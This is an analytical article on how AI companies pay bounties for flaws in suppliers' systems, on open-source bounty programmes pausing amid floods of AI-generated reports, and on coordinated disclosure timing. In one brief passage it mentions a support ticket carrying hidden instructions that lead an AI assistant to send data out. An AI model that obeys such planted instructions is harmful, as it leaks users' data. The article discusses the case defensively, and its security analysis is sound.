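The companies differ widely on whether to pay for flaws in suppliers' systems and how much. Anthropic may award $100 for a flaw that a third party repairs, while Microsoft may pay thousands of dollars. OpenAI paid $6,500 after the forum case but said the money was only for the flaw in its own system.

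### Why a company might pay for someone else's flaw

Microsoft makes the fullest case for paying. As Gallagher points out, attackers don't care who owns the code, so companies have reason to want reports of flaws in their suppliers' systems, and money is the usual way to get them. Microsoft also promises its own award when a flaw in third-party code affects its online services and no award exists for the work.

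The company may also have much more to lose than the supplier. Suppose Deskwell would pay $500 for the picture flaw, because the worst result for most of its customers is a few altered help pages. A finder who expects to spend a week looking for such flaws may decide that $500 isn't enough. Larkfield might have paid $3,000, because its customers could lose their private chats, but the finder won't know that if Larkfield's rules promise nothing for suppliers' flaws.

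Some suppliers pay nothing. A small open-source project may have no money for rewards, and a commercial supplier may exclude the kind of flaw that matters most to its customers. NodeBB, for instance, doesn't usually reward flaws caused by outdated dependencies.

A finder who expects no money may also not report the flaw. TechTarget's *How to start an enterprise bug bounty program* argues that without payment, many people who find a flaw would be slow to report it or wouldn't bother. This seems plausible for someone who finds a flaw by chance and would need an evening to write it up. But many finders report flaws without being paid. The Zero Day Initiative turned down any bounty for its Codex report, and OpenAI generally doesn't take part in bounties when it reports flaws in other firms' software.

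Finders could sell the flaw instead of reporting it. Winder reported in *Companies $100,000s in bug bounty payments*, an article from the early days of Apple's bounty, that the private firm Exodus Intelligence offered up to $500,000 for some iPhone flaws when Apple's maximum was $200,000. Neil Cook, a security architect Winder interviewed, said prices for the most severe and widespread flaws started at about $100,000, but that such flaws were rare.

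Few AI companies could outbid a broker for a flaw in a widely used library. They rarely need to, because a broker would have little interest in a flaw that affects only one help-centre supplier. The chance that an unpaid researcher won't report a flaw is therefore a better reason to pay than the chance that they will sell it.

Companies have long paid bounties for flaws in other people's code. Facebook awarded the researcher Andrew Leonov $40,000 for a flaw in third-party software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Top Ten Bug Bounty Rewards*.

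### Objections and replies

One objection to paying for reports of flaws in a supplier's system is that the company can't fix those flaws, so it would be paying for reports it can't use. OpenAI comes closest to this view. Its bounty terms promise credit to the first finder whose report "leads to a code or configuration change". According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, OpenAI also told researchers that its safety bounty exists "to reward for bug fixes".

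A company can often do something useful without changing the supplier's code. Larkfield could turn off picture uploads or cancel tokens until Deskwell finishes its repair. But the objection holds when a report leads to no change anywhere, and a company could reasonably pay nothing for that report.

Another objection to paying for a supplier's flaw is that two firms could pay for the same work. None of the three companies makes this objection openly, but Microsoft's promise to pay where no award exists seems designed to avoid it. Larkfield could instead top up the supplier's award. If Deskwell paid $2,000 for a flaw that Larkfield valued at $3,000, Larkfield would add $1,000. This works only if the finder is honest about the first payment, and it can be slow because Deskwell may take weeks to decide.

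Double payment seems a minor problem when only two firms are involved, since each learns about a danger to its own customers. It gets worse with shared components, because a finder could in principle send nearly the same report about a library as common as libheif to dozens of companies and ask each for a full reward. A company can limit this by paying more for evidence about its own systems than for news that a common library has a flaw.

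A third objection is that paying relieves the supplier of a cost it should bear. If Larkfield pays for Deskwell's flaws, Deskwell has less reason to start a bounty or to hire someone to keep its image library up to date. Infosecurity Magazine's opinion article *Is $50,000 for a Vulnerability Too Much?* makes a related argument about bounties in general. Its author, who once received $50 for a flaw in Zoom, writes that $50,000 could pay for an application security engineer or 10 to 20 professional tests, either of which would catch flaws before release.

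Microsoft would presumably answer that its payments raise security "for everyone who relies on this code". That is a good answer for open-source libraries, whose volunteers often have no security budget, but a weaker one for a profitable supplier. Larkfield could ask Deskwell to reimburse its awards when the contract comes up for renewal, but if Deskwell refuses, the objection still applies. This is a reason to pay more readily for flaws in volunteers' code than in a commercial product.

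The most serious objection to paying is that it rewards tests nobody permitted. OpenAI evidently had this in mind when it wrote that its award did not recognize "the actions against Discourse". Others raised the issue too. Hacktron's *Media* page lists an article from September 21, 2026, headlined "Did Hacktron's OpenAI probe go too far?"

A company can say that it pays for the finding and not for how the finder got it only if the forbidden step doesn't increase the award. If it does, the next finder may conclude that breaking into a supplier is worth the risk, however the company describes the payment. Larkfield should therefore pay the same for its faulty cookie whether the finder noticed it in their own browser or found it after taking over Deskwell's server.

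TechTarget warns that a bounty's costs could get out of control if there are many flaws, and paying for suppliers' flaws adds many more. Microsoft can afford this, but a small AI company would need a cap. *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Microsoft paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers, an average of about $35,600 each. The total was about $3 million more than the figure Microsoft gave when it announced its broader rule in December 2025. The rule may have contributed to the increase, but Abdullahi also points to growing participation and reports written with AI.

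On balance, the arguments support paying something, but less than the full rate, for a report of a supplier's flaw when the report helps the company protect its users and nobody else pays a reasonable amount. The company would pay less because it gets less from such a report than from one about its own code.

### The rules in use

OpenAI hasn't published a general rule against paying for flaws in suppliers' systems, so the forum award is the best evidence of how it handles a report that covers flaws in both its own systems and a supplier's.

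OpenAI's safety bounty pays for some flaws that involve outside tools. SecurityWeek reports that researchers may earn up to $7,500 for a severe problem they can reproduce consistently. The problem must lie in the design or implementation of an active OpenAI product, and the researcher must recommend clear steps to fix it.

These conditions matter in the earlier example of a support ticket with hidden instructions. A finder who recommends that OpenAI's assistant ask the user before sending data out has named a fix that OpenAI can make, but recommending only that the ticketing firm filter its tickets probably wouldn't count as one. Even a good report could earn nothing if the test broke the ticketing firm's terms of service.

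Microsoft promises to pay for critical flaws where no other award exists, but it is unclear whether a small award from the code's owner would release Microsoft from that promise. If it does, a finder could miss out on thousands of dollars because the owner offered $50.

Microsoft has a price list for flaws in Microsoft 365. It pays $300 to $20,000, depending on the type of flaw, its severity and whether the report is complete. An incomplete report earns a tenth of the full amount. For example, a critical authentication flaw earns $12,000 with a complete report and $1,200 with an incomplete one.

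That gap gives finders a strong reason to gather more proof, which is useful when they are testing Microsoft's own code. It could do harm when the missing proof is on a supplier's server, because the finder would gain $10,800 by going further than the supplier allows. A company could avoid this by finishing the proof itself. If Larkfield's engineers can confirm in ten minutes that a token opens private chats, they should treat the report as complete.

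One sentence of Anthropic's bounty rules covers suppliers' flaws. Anthropic may award $100 "at our discretion" for flaws that third parties fix while Anthropic coordinates. It offers the same amount for reports that lead it to document a security risk. The sum is best understood as a thank-you, since it would hardly pay for the time it takes to write a careful report.

The $100 is conditional on Anthropic coordinating the repair, so someone who goes straight to the supplier, as Anthropic's older policy recommends, might not qualify for it. Few people will change their plans over that amount, but a company that offered more would need to fix the wording.

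### Anthropic's 7-day and 30-day limits

Anthropic's two time limits for publicly known flaws seem to conflict. The company decides case by case on "public" zero-days patched less than 7 days ago, but normally pays nothing for "widely publicized" ones until a patch is 30 days old.

It would be strange if both clauses covered the same flaws, because a report sent three days after the patch might then earn a payment, while one sent two weeks after it would normally earn nothing, even though Anthropic would have had more time to update.

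The clauses make more sense if "widely publicized" describes a smaller group of flaws than "public". A flaw that has been in the news for a week will bring Anthropic hundreds of identical reports about something its engineers already know. A flaw that appears only in a library's change log is public too, but Anthropic may well have missed it. On this reading, the limits work like this:

| Age of the official patch | Widely publicized flaw | Other public flaw |
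|---|---|---|
| No patch yet | Normally no award | Neither clause applies |
| Less than 7 days | Normally no award | Case by case |
| 7 to 29 days | Normally no award | Ordinary rules |
| 30 days or more | Ordinary rules | Ordinary rules |

This is the most sensible reading, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed it. The exclusions are also "subject to Anthropic's discretion", so Anthropic could pay in any of these cases.

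Even then, it isn't always clear when a patch became available. According to Hacktron, the maintainers of libheif had fixed the faulty code the year before the forum attack, which is well past both limits. But Debian hadn't yet passed the fix on to its users. A company that relied on Debian's package could argue that it had no official patch to install, while a finder could answer that the library's maintainers had released one.

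Larkfield could avoid both problems with a single limit:

> We do not normally pay for reports of a publicly known flaw until 30 days after a fix becomes available for the version we run. We may pay sooner if you show that our settings make the flaw worse, or that we have missed it.

### OpenAI's rates from November 2026

OpenAI's bounty program began in 2023 with a maximum reward of $20,000. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reports that OpenAI later raised the maximum to $100,000 for high-impact flaws. The program's Bugcrowd page still showed $20,000 in November 2025, so OpenAI may have kept the larger sum as a separate category or failed to update the page.

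On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced higher ordinary rates. The midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI now pays up to $30,000, before bonuses, for a critical flaw in a core product and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one.

Three kinds of bonus then multiply the base amount:

- **Quality.** A reliable demonstration that helps engineers isolate the bug earns an extra 15%, so the multiplier is 1.15.
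- **Priority.** A flaw in a recently launched feature can earn a multiplier of 1.30. OpenAI will run short campaigns for such features.
- **Loyalty.** Regular contributors move up through five tiers, with larger bonuses at higher tiers. The top tier is called 31337, a hacker spelling of "elite".

Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives the first two multipliers and a total of $171,925 for an exceptional flaw that earns all three bonuses, but no figure for the top loyalty tier. The total implies that it is also 1.15:

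100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 171,925

Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports a second OpenAI example that supports this. The reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577, and 30,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 comes to $51,577.50. The match is too close to be a coincidence, but it shows only that both examples use the same combined multiplier of about 1.72. The loyalty figure remains an inference until someone checks it against OpenAI's table.

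Most finders will get less than these examples suggest. Someone reporting to OpenAI for the first time could earn at most $34,500 for a high-quality report of a critical flaw in an older feature, unless OpenAI considers the flaw exceptional. Both of OpenAI's totals are hypothetical.

The new rates also apply to reports that OpenAI had received but not yet paid for, and OpenAI will make up the difference on those it paid for in the 30 days before the announcement. Anthropic instead applies the policy that was in force when the finder disclosed the flaw. Finders get more under OpenAI's approach when rates rise, but Anthropic's would protect them from a cut.

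The increase followed some low payments. Punto Informatico reports that researchers at Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a flaw that let them read private chats. The same article gives a flaw that exposes users' messages as an example of one worth up to $100,000. The two flaws may not be comparable, since an attack that works on anyone is much worse than one that needs the victim's help, and the article doesn't explain how the Parameter Labs attack worked. But if the flaw exposed many users' chats without their help, $5,000 was far too little. The article also doesn't give the date of the payment, so it is unclear whether Parameter Labs could claim the difference.

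### Whether $6,500 was enough

Hacktron can't claim the difference for the forum case. OpenAI paid on September 1, about a month too early for the top-up.

A $6,500 reward was normal at the time. It was the most that OpenAI ordinarily paid, and it matches the old reward in OpenAI's example of a one-click account takeover. The sign-in flaw was about as serious. An attacker first needed control of the forum, but could then reach the account of anyone who logged in there.

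The sum looks small given what the flaw exposed, including employees' accounts and a way into OpenAI's private code. OpenAI could have called the finding exceptional and paid up to $100,000, and it hasn't explained why it didn't. One good reason would be that much of the evidence came from tests its rules forbade, and a very large award would have encouraged others to run similar tests.

The researchers have earned far more elsewhere. Hacktron's *Harsh Jaiswal*, a staff profile, lists $115,000 from Meta and $50,000 from Apple for flaws that let him run commands on their servers. Hacktron's *Mohan Pedhapati* reports that his team won $170,000 of the more than $1 million that Vercel, a web-hosting company, paid for ways around its firewall's protection against a flaw called React2Shell. These are the firm's own claims, and the comparison with Meta and Apple is imperfect because the server that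 the researchers took over in the OpenAI case belonged to Discourse's side of the chain, which the award didn't cover.

The cost of the work doesn't settle the matter either. The reward covered the team's AI model bill twice over, but that bill leaves out the time of three skilled people, which would have cost any employer much more.

The award was therefore fair under the published rates but low for the value of the sign-in flaw. Under OpenAI's later prices, a similar flaw could now earn more than five times as much with a good report, which also suggests the award was low. The researchers got other benefits, including wide publicity and, in November, the partnership that Zhang announced. Neither company has published what OpenAI pays under the partnership. For work on suppliers' connections, a contract like this may suit both sides better than a bounty, because the researchers know before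 they start what they may test and what they will earn.

### One report, priced under each rule

The following prices are illustrative. Suppose a finder reports two flaws to an AI company. The first is a sign-in flaw in the company's forum, which gives visitors a token that also opens their private chats. The second is in an image library used by the supplier that hosts the forum, and it lets an attacker take over the server with a picture. The finder had permission for every test and wrote a complete report. The company rates the sign-in flaw as critical but not exceptional, and the finder gets no loyalty or priority bonus.

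| Rules | Sign-in flaw (company-side) | Picture flaw (supplier-side) | Likely total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before November 2026 | Up to $6,500 | $0 | Up to $6,500 |
| OpenAI, from November 2026 | Up to $30,000 × 1.15 = $34,500 | $0 | Up to $34,500 |
| Microsoft 365, October 2026 | $12,000 as an authentication flaw | $0, because the rules exclude community forums and third-party hosts | $12,000 |
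| Anthropic, May 2026 | Its ordinary award, which the policy text doesn't state | $100 at most, if Anthropic coordinates the repair | The ordinary award plus up to $100 |

The OpenAI rows assume that OpenAI would treat the supplier's flaw as it did in the forum case. The Microsoft figure is also uncertain. In 2018 Microsoft moved identity-related flaws to a separate bounty, which may pay a different amount for a faulty sign-in. Microsoft could also pay for the picture flaw under its Standard Award Policy, which covers some reports that fall outside a particular programme.

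Under all four sets of rules, nearly all the money is for the company-side flaw. A finder who reported only the picture flaw would earn between nothing and $100, apart from a possible discretionary award from Microsoft. That finder would do better to report it to the supplier, which is probably the right result if the supplier has a bounty.

The result changes if the company runs the faulty library itself. Suppose the same library handled pictures in Microsoft Teams. Microsoft counts third-party components as part of that service, so the picture flaw would qualify if its effect were serious enough. The price list has no row for memory flaws, so the award could depend heavily on how Microsoft classified the flaw. A critical flaw would earn $15,000 as code injection but $8,000 as improper input validation. If the finder sent both flaws in one submission, Microsoft would pay only the higher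 award.

### Deciding on an out-of-scope report

A company can't set a reward in advance for every flaw in its suppliers' systems, so it needs some discretion. But discretion makes rewards hard to predict, and two employees may treat similar reports differently. A short procedure helps with both problems. Larkfield should start it only after its engineers have begun to limit the damage, so that a debate about money doesn't delay them.

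Suppose Larkfield pays $5,000 for a critical flaw of its own and sets aside a discretionary award of $250 to $2,000 for suppliers' flaws. Its staff could ask these questions in order:

1. **Did the finder demand money before giving the details, threaten anyone, or deliberately take or damage other people's data?** If so, pay nothing. Anthropic forbids finders to make payment a condition of disclosure, and OpenAI also requires reports to be unconditional. Simply asking about a reward is fine.
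2. **Does the report reveal a flaw that Larkfield can repair itself?** If so, pay the ordinary rate for that flaw, even if the report gives a supplier's address. If the finder had to stop before proving it, Larkfield's engineers should complete the proof.
3. **Did the supplier-side part of the report lead to a useful change?** Larkfield might have suspended a feature, or Deskwell might have repaired the help centre sooner. If nothing changed, thank the finder and pay nothing for that part.
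4. **Did the finder deliberately test the supplier's system without permission?** If so, pay nothing for the supplier-side part. Don't reduce the award for an accident that the finder reported at once.
5. **Has anyone else paid for the supplier's flaw?** Give Deskwell 30 days to decide. If it pays less than Larkfield's discretionary award would have been, make up the difference. If Deskwell pays nothing or doesn't answer, pay the whole award.

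For example, one finder discovers the picture flaw in a private copy of Deskwell's software. The finder suspects that the help centre's token opens private chats, but doesn't access the live server to check. Larkfield's engineers confirm the suspicion and fix the cookie. Deskwell repairs the software but pays nothing. Larkfield pays the finder $5,000 for the cookie flaw and, say, $1,000 for the picture flaw.

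The second finder takes over Deskwell's live server, copies a token from a test account and uses it to prove the same point. Larkfield pays $5,000 for the cookie and nothing for the rest. The careful finder therefore earns more, whereas the reverse happens when a company pays only for a dramatic demonstration.

Refusing to pay the second finder would discourage such tests more strongly, but it would also give someone who has already gone too far a reason to say nothing, leaving Larkfield's customers exposed. Some people, quite possibly including Deskwell, will still think the finder should get nothing. Larkfield could reasonably refuse if the finder had ignored an explicit warning or done the same thing before.

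Larkfield should tell the finder in writing what each part of the award covers, as OpenAI did in September. Otherwise the finder may take the money as approval of every step. The message could be brief:

> We are paying you $5,000 for the cookie flaw, which we have now fixed. This award does not cover your test of Deskwell's server. Our rules did not permit that test, and we cannot permit it on Deskwell's behalf.

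A second employee should approve each discretionary award and check it against earlier ones. Larkfield could also publish a few past awards, without names or technical details, once the flaws are fixed. Finders would then know roughly what Larkfield might pay for a flaw in a supplier's system before they start looking for one.

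## What happened to bounties for shared open-source code

Deskwell has paying customers, so it has the money and a reason to fix its software. The maintainers of an open-source library may have no money or staff, even if thousands of companies run their code.

One example is curl, a tool and library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes on his blog that it has perhaps thirty billion installations (*Tag Archives*, daniel.haxx.se). Curl's security team had seven members in September 2025, according to his *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). No company owns curl, but some firms buy support contracts, which let a few developers work on it full time.

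When someone finds a flaw in a library, each company that uses it gets only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a flaw in an image library would cost each of 1,000 companies $500. Finding it is worth $500,000 to them together, but no single company has reason to pay more than $500, and each would prefer that another paid. The companies can solve this by pooling their money, or one large company can pay for its own reasons. Programmes of both kinds existed for years, but three of the best known stopped paying or cut back in 2026.

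### The Internet Bug Bounty

The Internet Bug Bounty was a pooled fund. HackerOne (2026), which runs it, describes it as crowdfunded and dates it to 2013. Someone who found a flaw in an open-source project had to report it to the maintainers, and could claim a reward only after the maintainers had fixed it and published an advisory. The finder got 80% of the reward and the project 20%.

CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026) puts the program's total payouts at more than $1.5 million. That is roughly $115,000 a year across all projects, less than OpenAI now advertises for one exceptional flaw with all bonuses included.

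HackerOne stopped taking new submissions to the fund for open-source bounties on March 27, 2026. It explained that AI-assisted research was uncovering flaws faster and that the balance between discoveries and the capacity to fix them had shifted. HackerOne didn't mention false reports in its notice, and the fund had some protection from them because maintainers had to weed them out and confirm each flaw before it was eligible. IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?* nonetheless groups the pause with programmes that closed because of "AI slop", or low-quality reports written with AI.

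The notice also gives no count of reports to the fund. The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?* cites HackerOne figures showing that its whole platform received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, up 76% from a year earlier, and that about a quarter of them were valid.

Node.js, a widely used system for running web applications, still accepts reports but can no longer pay for them without the fund, according to an InfoWorld article quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

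### curl's bounty

The Internet Bug Bounty also paid curl's rewards. The project's bounty ran from April 2019 to January 31, 2026. Stenberg counts 87 confirmed flaws and over $100,000 in payments, or about $1,150 per flaw. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports identified a real security flaw, but fewer than 5% did in 2025.

The team was getting three or four reports a week by then, and assessing one could take several people hours to days. In January 2026, seven arrived within 16 hours. Some described real bugs, but none of those was a security flaw, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*. Stenberg said he was ending the rewards mainly to remove the incentive to submit badly researched reports.

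Bounty money can't fully explain the sharp rise in reports to curl. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby and Rails, and found that their report numbers had stayed mostly flat or fallen slightly. Stenberg suspected that the rewards mattered a lot but couldn't say why curl fared worse than the others.

Reports to curl fell at first after the rewards ended. But by April 2026 curl was receiving them at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% revealed real security flaws, according to daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). In October curl received about ten new reports a day for several days, as Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. None of these finders could expect a reward from curl.

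### Google's open-source programme

Google paid for reports of flaws in open-source software it had released. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) dates the programme to 2022. Google's published rules offered $101 to $7,500 for flaws in the software, depending on the project's importance, and up to $31,337 for supply-chain flaws, which could let an attacker tamper with the code or packages that users download.

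The programme also covered flaws in third-party components used in Google's projects, but only if the finder showed that the flaw affected Google's software and waited until 30 days after the component's maintainers had released a fix.

In March 2026 Google began to require better proof for some reports, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, a service that feeds unusual input to open-source programs to make them fail, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). On October 1 Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws, blaming a large rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions*.

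Google still accepts supply-chain reports and has promised an update in early 2027. Its statement doesn't include the number of reports or the exact share that were valid. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* puts Google's total bounty payments for 2025 at $17 million, but it is unclear how much of that went to open-source flaws.

### Cheap to write, slow to check

According to IT Brew, the database company Turso, which closed its bounty in May 2026, estimated that a bad report takes perhaps a minute to generate but hours to read and answer. Because reports take so little time to generate, people who submit them can make money even if nearly all their reports are wrong.

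Suppose the maintainers of an image library pay $1,000 for each confirmed flaw, and a finder can produce a report with an AI tool for $2. The finder breaks even when one report in 500 is right. If the maintainers spend three hours on each report, they must work 1,500 hours to learn about that one flaw.

Suppose the maintainers have 40 hours a week for security work and need 10 hours to fix each real flaw. The table compares three situations.

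| Situation | Reports a week | Share valid | Hours checking | Real flaws | Hours repairing | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI tools | 4 | 15% | 12 | 0.6 | 6 | 18 |
| Many false reports | 20 | 5% | 60 | 1 | 10 | 70 |
| Twice as many, but better | 40 | 15% | 120 | 6 | 60 | 180 |

False reports triple the checking time per real flaw, from 20 hours to 60. In the last row, checking time is back to 20 hours per real flaw, but the maintainers are worse off than in the earlier rows because they fall 140 hours further behind each week and their queue contains more exploitable flaws. These numbers are invented, but the change between the last two rows resembles what happened at curl between 2025 and spring 2026.

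### AI-assisted reports that are right

A ban on AI-written reports would shut out many real flaws. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* says the maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js backed up Stenberg's account that good reports were arriving in overwhelming numbers. In another post in daniel.haxx.se's *Tag Archives*, Stenberg credits AI scanning tools with 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, probably including fixes for a dozen or more security flaws. Attackers can use similar tools, so maintainers can't safely ignore such findings.

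AI tools often mistake an ordinary bug for a security flaw. In November 2026, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 reports of security flaws. The curl team confirmed five, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). Another 36 described real bugs in which the team saw no security effect, and three described things that weren't bugs at all. The last was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. The team had recently become stricter about what counts as a minor flaw, so it might have confirmed slightly more of the reports a year earlier.

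This may partly explain why Google complained of invalid reports in the same month that Stenberg said they had nearly disappeared at curl. If Google counts harmless bugs as invalid, it would have counted most of that batch as invalid too. Google was also still paying for reports, which probably attracted more speculative ones. Neither organisation has published enough detail to show how much each factor mattered.

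Limits on submissions can also block good reports. Apple capped how many reports each finder could have open and made those who reached the cap wait 30 days, according to Sims in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*. Bynario, a small Italian security firm, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in Apple's Mac software in three weeks. It sent Apple five reports in 2026 before the cap stopped it from reporting a flaw that could give an attacker full control of a Mac, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026).

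The case against Apple is weaker than it first appears. An attacker would already need access to the Mac's screen sharing, and the widely repeated black-market value of up to $200,000 is an estimate by Bynario's own chief executive, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*. Apple also lets finders request a higher limit on reports, and it is unclear whether Bynario had asked for one. Apple has since contacted the firm and is reviewing its reports. But Bynario had sent Apple eight reports the year before, so Apple had some record to judge it by. A limit that rose with each confirmed report would restrain careless finders without delaying good ones for long.

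### Proof, smaller rewards and public reports

The most obvious way to stop false reports is to require a working proof of the flaw. Daniel Andrew, head of security at the firm Intruder, told IT Brew that false reports can't include a good proof. People who find flaws in open-source code can safely build the proof on a private copy.

However, proofs have become much easier to produce. Stenberg says this once complicated part of a finder's work now takes "a prompt or two". The 45 claims from Anthropic's scanner came with proofs, but 40 of them weren't security flaws by curl's standards. A proof shows that the software misbehaves, but somebody must still decide whether an attacker could gain anything from it. Larkfield's rule that a finder must explain how an outsider could reach the flaw helps, though an AI tool can write a plausible explanation too.

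GitHub changed the rewards instead. In May 2026 it began giving branded merchandise rather than money for low-risk findings, and in July it split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). In the image-library example, offering a T-shirt would remove most of the profit from sending hundreds of minor claims. But it would also give finders a stronger reason to exaggerate, since only a serious flaw would earn cash. Stenberg had already complained about finders who misrepresented small problems as critical.

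Stenberg also rejected charging a fee for each report, because international payments and refunds would create more work and the fee would deter some people with real findings. Since October 26, curl has instead asked finders to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) admits that each report will take as much work as before but hopes that more people will share the work. Outsiders can help assess a claim or check a fix, which they couldn't do when only the security team saw the report.

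### Money and patches for maintainers

None of these measures gives maintainers much more time. Stenberg has asked companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts so that the project can pay more developers. In March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, GitHub, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services contributed to a $12.5 million package for two open-source security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, ITPro reports. That is about eight times the Internet Bug Bounty's total awards, as reported by CSO Online.

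Money takes time to help because a new developer must first learn the code. When Stenberg's team was already overwhelmed, he wrote that it was a little late for help in the short term.

A company can also donate a patch, and Google still rewards people who improve the security of open-source projects through its Patch Rewards Program. But a bad patch creates more work for maintainers. In a test by researchers at 1Password, 49.3% of AI-written patches left open at least one existing way to exploit the flaw, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. The results were much better when the researchers gave the AI proper background information. Some of the patches from Anthropic's scanner were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often the maintainers had to work out the fix themselves. A company should therefore have one of its own engineers test a patch before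 offering it.

### What an AI company should pay for

An AI company that offers money for flaws in open-source components also creates work for the maintainers. If Larkfield advertised $1,000 for any flaw in its image library, finders would send their claims to the library's maintainers, who would have to check them without pay. Anthropic's $100 award is probably too small to create much extra work. Microsoft's promise to pay where no other award exists could matter more now that the Internet Bug Bounty has paused.

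This problem doesn't arise when Larkfield pays its ordinary rate for flaws it can fix itself, such as an outdated copy of the library, because its own staff do the checking.

For a new flaw in the library's code, it could borrow from the older programmes:

> We pay for a new flaw in an open-source component only if it affects our service and the maintainers have confirmed and fixed it. We give 20% of the award to the project if it accepts money. If our users are in danger, we ask you to tell us as soon as you have told the maintainers. You do not need to wait for the fix.

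The last two sentences correct a weakness in Google's rule, whose 30-day wait could hold back a warning that Larkfield needs at once.

Larkfield should probably spend most of its open-source security budget on maintainers, at least for popular projects. The surge of unpaid reports at curl suggests that such projects no longer need to pay people to look for flaws. But with $20,000 a year, Larkfield could pay for only 250 hours of a maintainer's time at $80 an hour, less than a week and a half of the work in the table's last row, so it would do better to contribute to a shared fund or buy a support contract alongside other users.

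A little-known component may need more scrutiny. If only Larkfield and a few other firms use it, perhaps nobody is scanning it, and its maintainers may have time for a few more reports. In that case Larkfield could ask the maintainers whether they would welcome a small bounty, or pay a specialist to examine the code and write the fixes.

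## Agreeing when details are published

Finders usually want to publish what they found, whether or not anyone paid them. Publication gives them credit and helps other engineers avoid the same mistake. But attackers read these reports too, so most of the industry practises coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and agrees with them when the details will become public. The period of silence until then is called an embargo.

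When one firm is responsible for the whole flaw, it and the finder only have to agree on one publication date. A supplier complicates this because the two firms may finish their repairs weeks apart. Larkfield can fix its cookie in an afternoon, while Deskwell may need two weeks to fix its picture handling. Larkfield could then safely discuss its own flaw before Deskwell's customers are protected.

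### Three parties, then hundreds

Two international standards describe how a software maker should handle flaws in its products. ISO/IEC 29147 covers the maker's dealings with outsiders, from receiving a report to publishing an advisory, which is a public notice about a flaw and its fix. ISO/IEC 30111 covers internal work, such as confirming the flaw and developing the fix. Neither sets a deadline for publication.

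The *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the role of a coordinator, a neutral body that can step in when a finder gets no answer or when a flaw affects many firms. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which produced the guide, publishes flaws 45 days after the initial report by default. In its guidelines for cases with several parties, FIRST, an association of incident response teams, advises the parties to build contacts in advance, keep users' exposure short, and prepare to act at once if details leak.

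For Larkfield and Deskwell, this advice leads to roughly the following steps:

1. The finder reports the cookie to Larkfield and the picture flaw to Deskwell on the same day, and proposes a publication date to both.
2. Each firm confirms its own part and estimates how long the repair will take.
3. All three agree on a date after the slower repair. They also agree to publish sooner if details leak or attacks begin.
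4. Larkfield repairs its cookie but says nothing in public that points to the picture flaw.
5. Deskwell repairs its software and publishes an advisory.
6. The finder publishes the technical details, and Larkfield publishes an account of its own flaw.

Deskwell also has hundreds of other customers, and some may have made Larkfield's mistake with their own cookies. If Deskwell tells them all during the embargo, one of them will probably leak the details. Google Project Zero (2019), which looks for flaws in widely used software, does not share its reports with affected third parties by default. It has seen sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

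But customers who are told nothing can't protect themselves. Deskwell could ask all of them to check what their help-centre tokens permit, without explaining why. This is less informative than a full report, but attackers would learn almost nothing from it.

Project Zero tried something similar in July 2025. It began announcing, within about a week of each report, which firm or project received it, which product was affected, and the deadline. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, wanted to shorten the "upstream patch gap", the time between a supplier's fix and its arrival in the products that depend on it. The team published no technical details at that stage.

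Anthropic has also loosened its rules on warning others about flaws. Its Project Glasswing gives selected partners access to Claude Mythos to look for flaws. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, partners may now warn other organisations that could be exposed to the same flaws, as well as maintainers, regulators and the press, as long as they follow responsible disclosure norms.

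### Where the 90 days came from

For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, its researchers let software makers choose when details of flaws were published. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The team therefore set a fixed 90-day deadline, after which it would publish the details whether or not a fix was ready.

Google (2015) extended this approach to the rest of the company and cited similar policies elsewhere, including deadlines of 90 days at Yahoo and 120 days at the Zero Day Initiative. Nobody seems to have calculated that 90 days was the best deadline. Project Zero says it tries to set deadlines that are ambitious but achievable.

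Software makers usually met Project Zero's deadlines. Of the 1,927 flaws the team reported between February 2015 and July 2025, they fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period, or 96.9% in total. That figure may overstate what an ordinary finder can expect, because Project Zero acknowledges that some firms put its reports ahead of others that have no deadline.

From 2021, Google Project Zero also gave users time to install a fix. Under its *90+30 policy*, if a firm released a fix within 90 days, the team published the details 30 days after the release. For a fix released on day 47, for example, it would publish the details on day 77.

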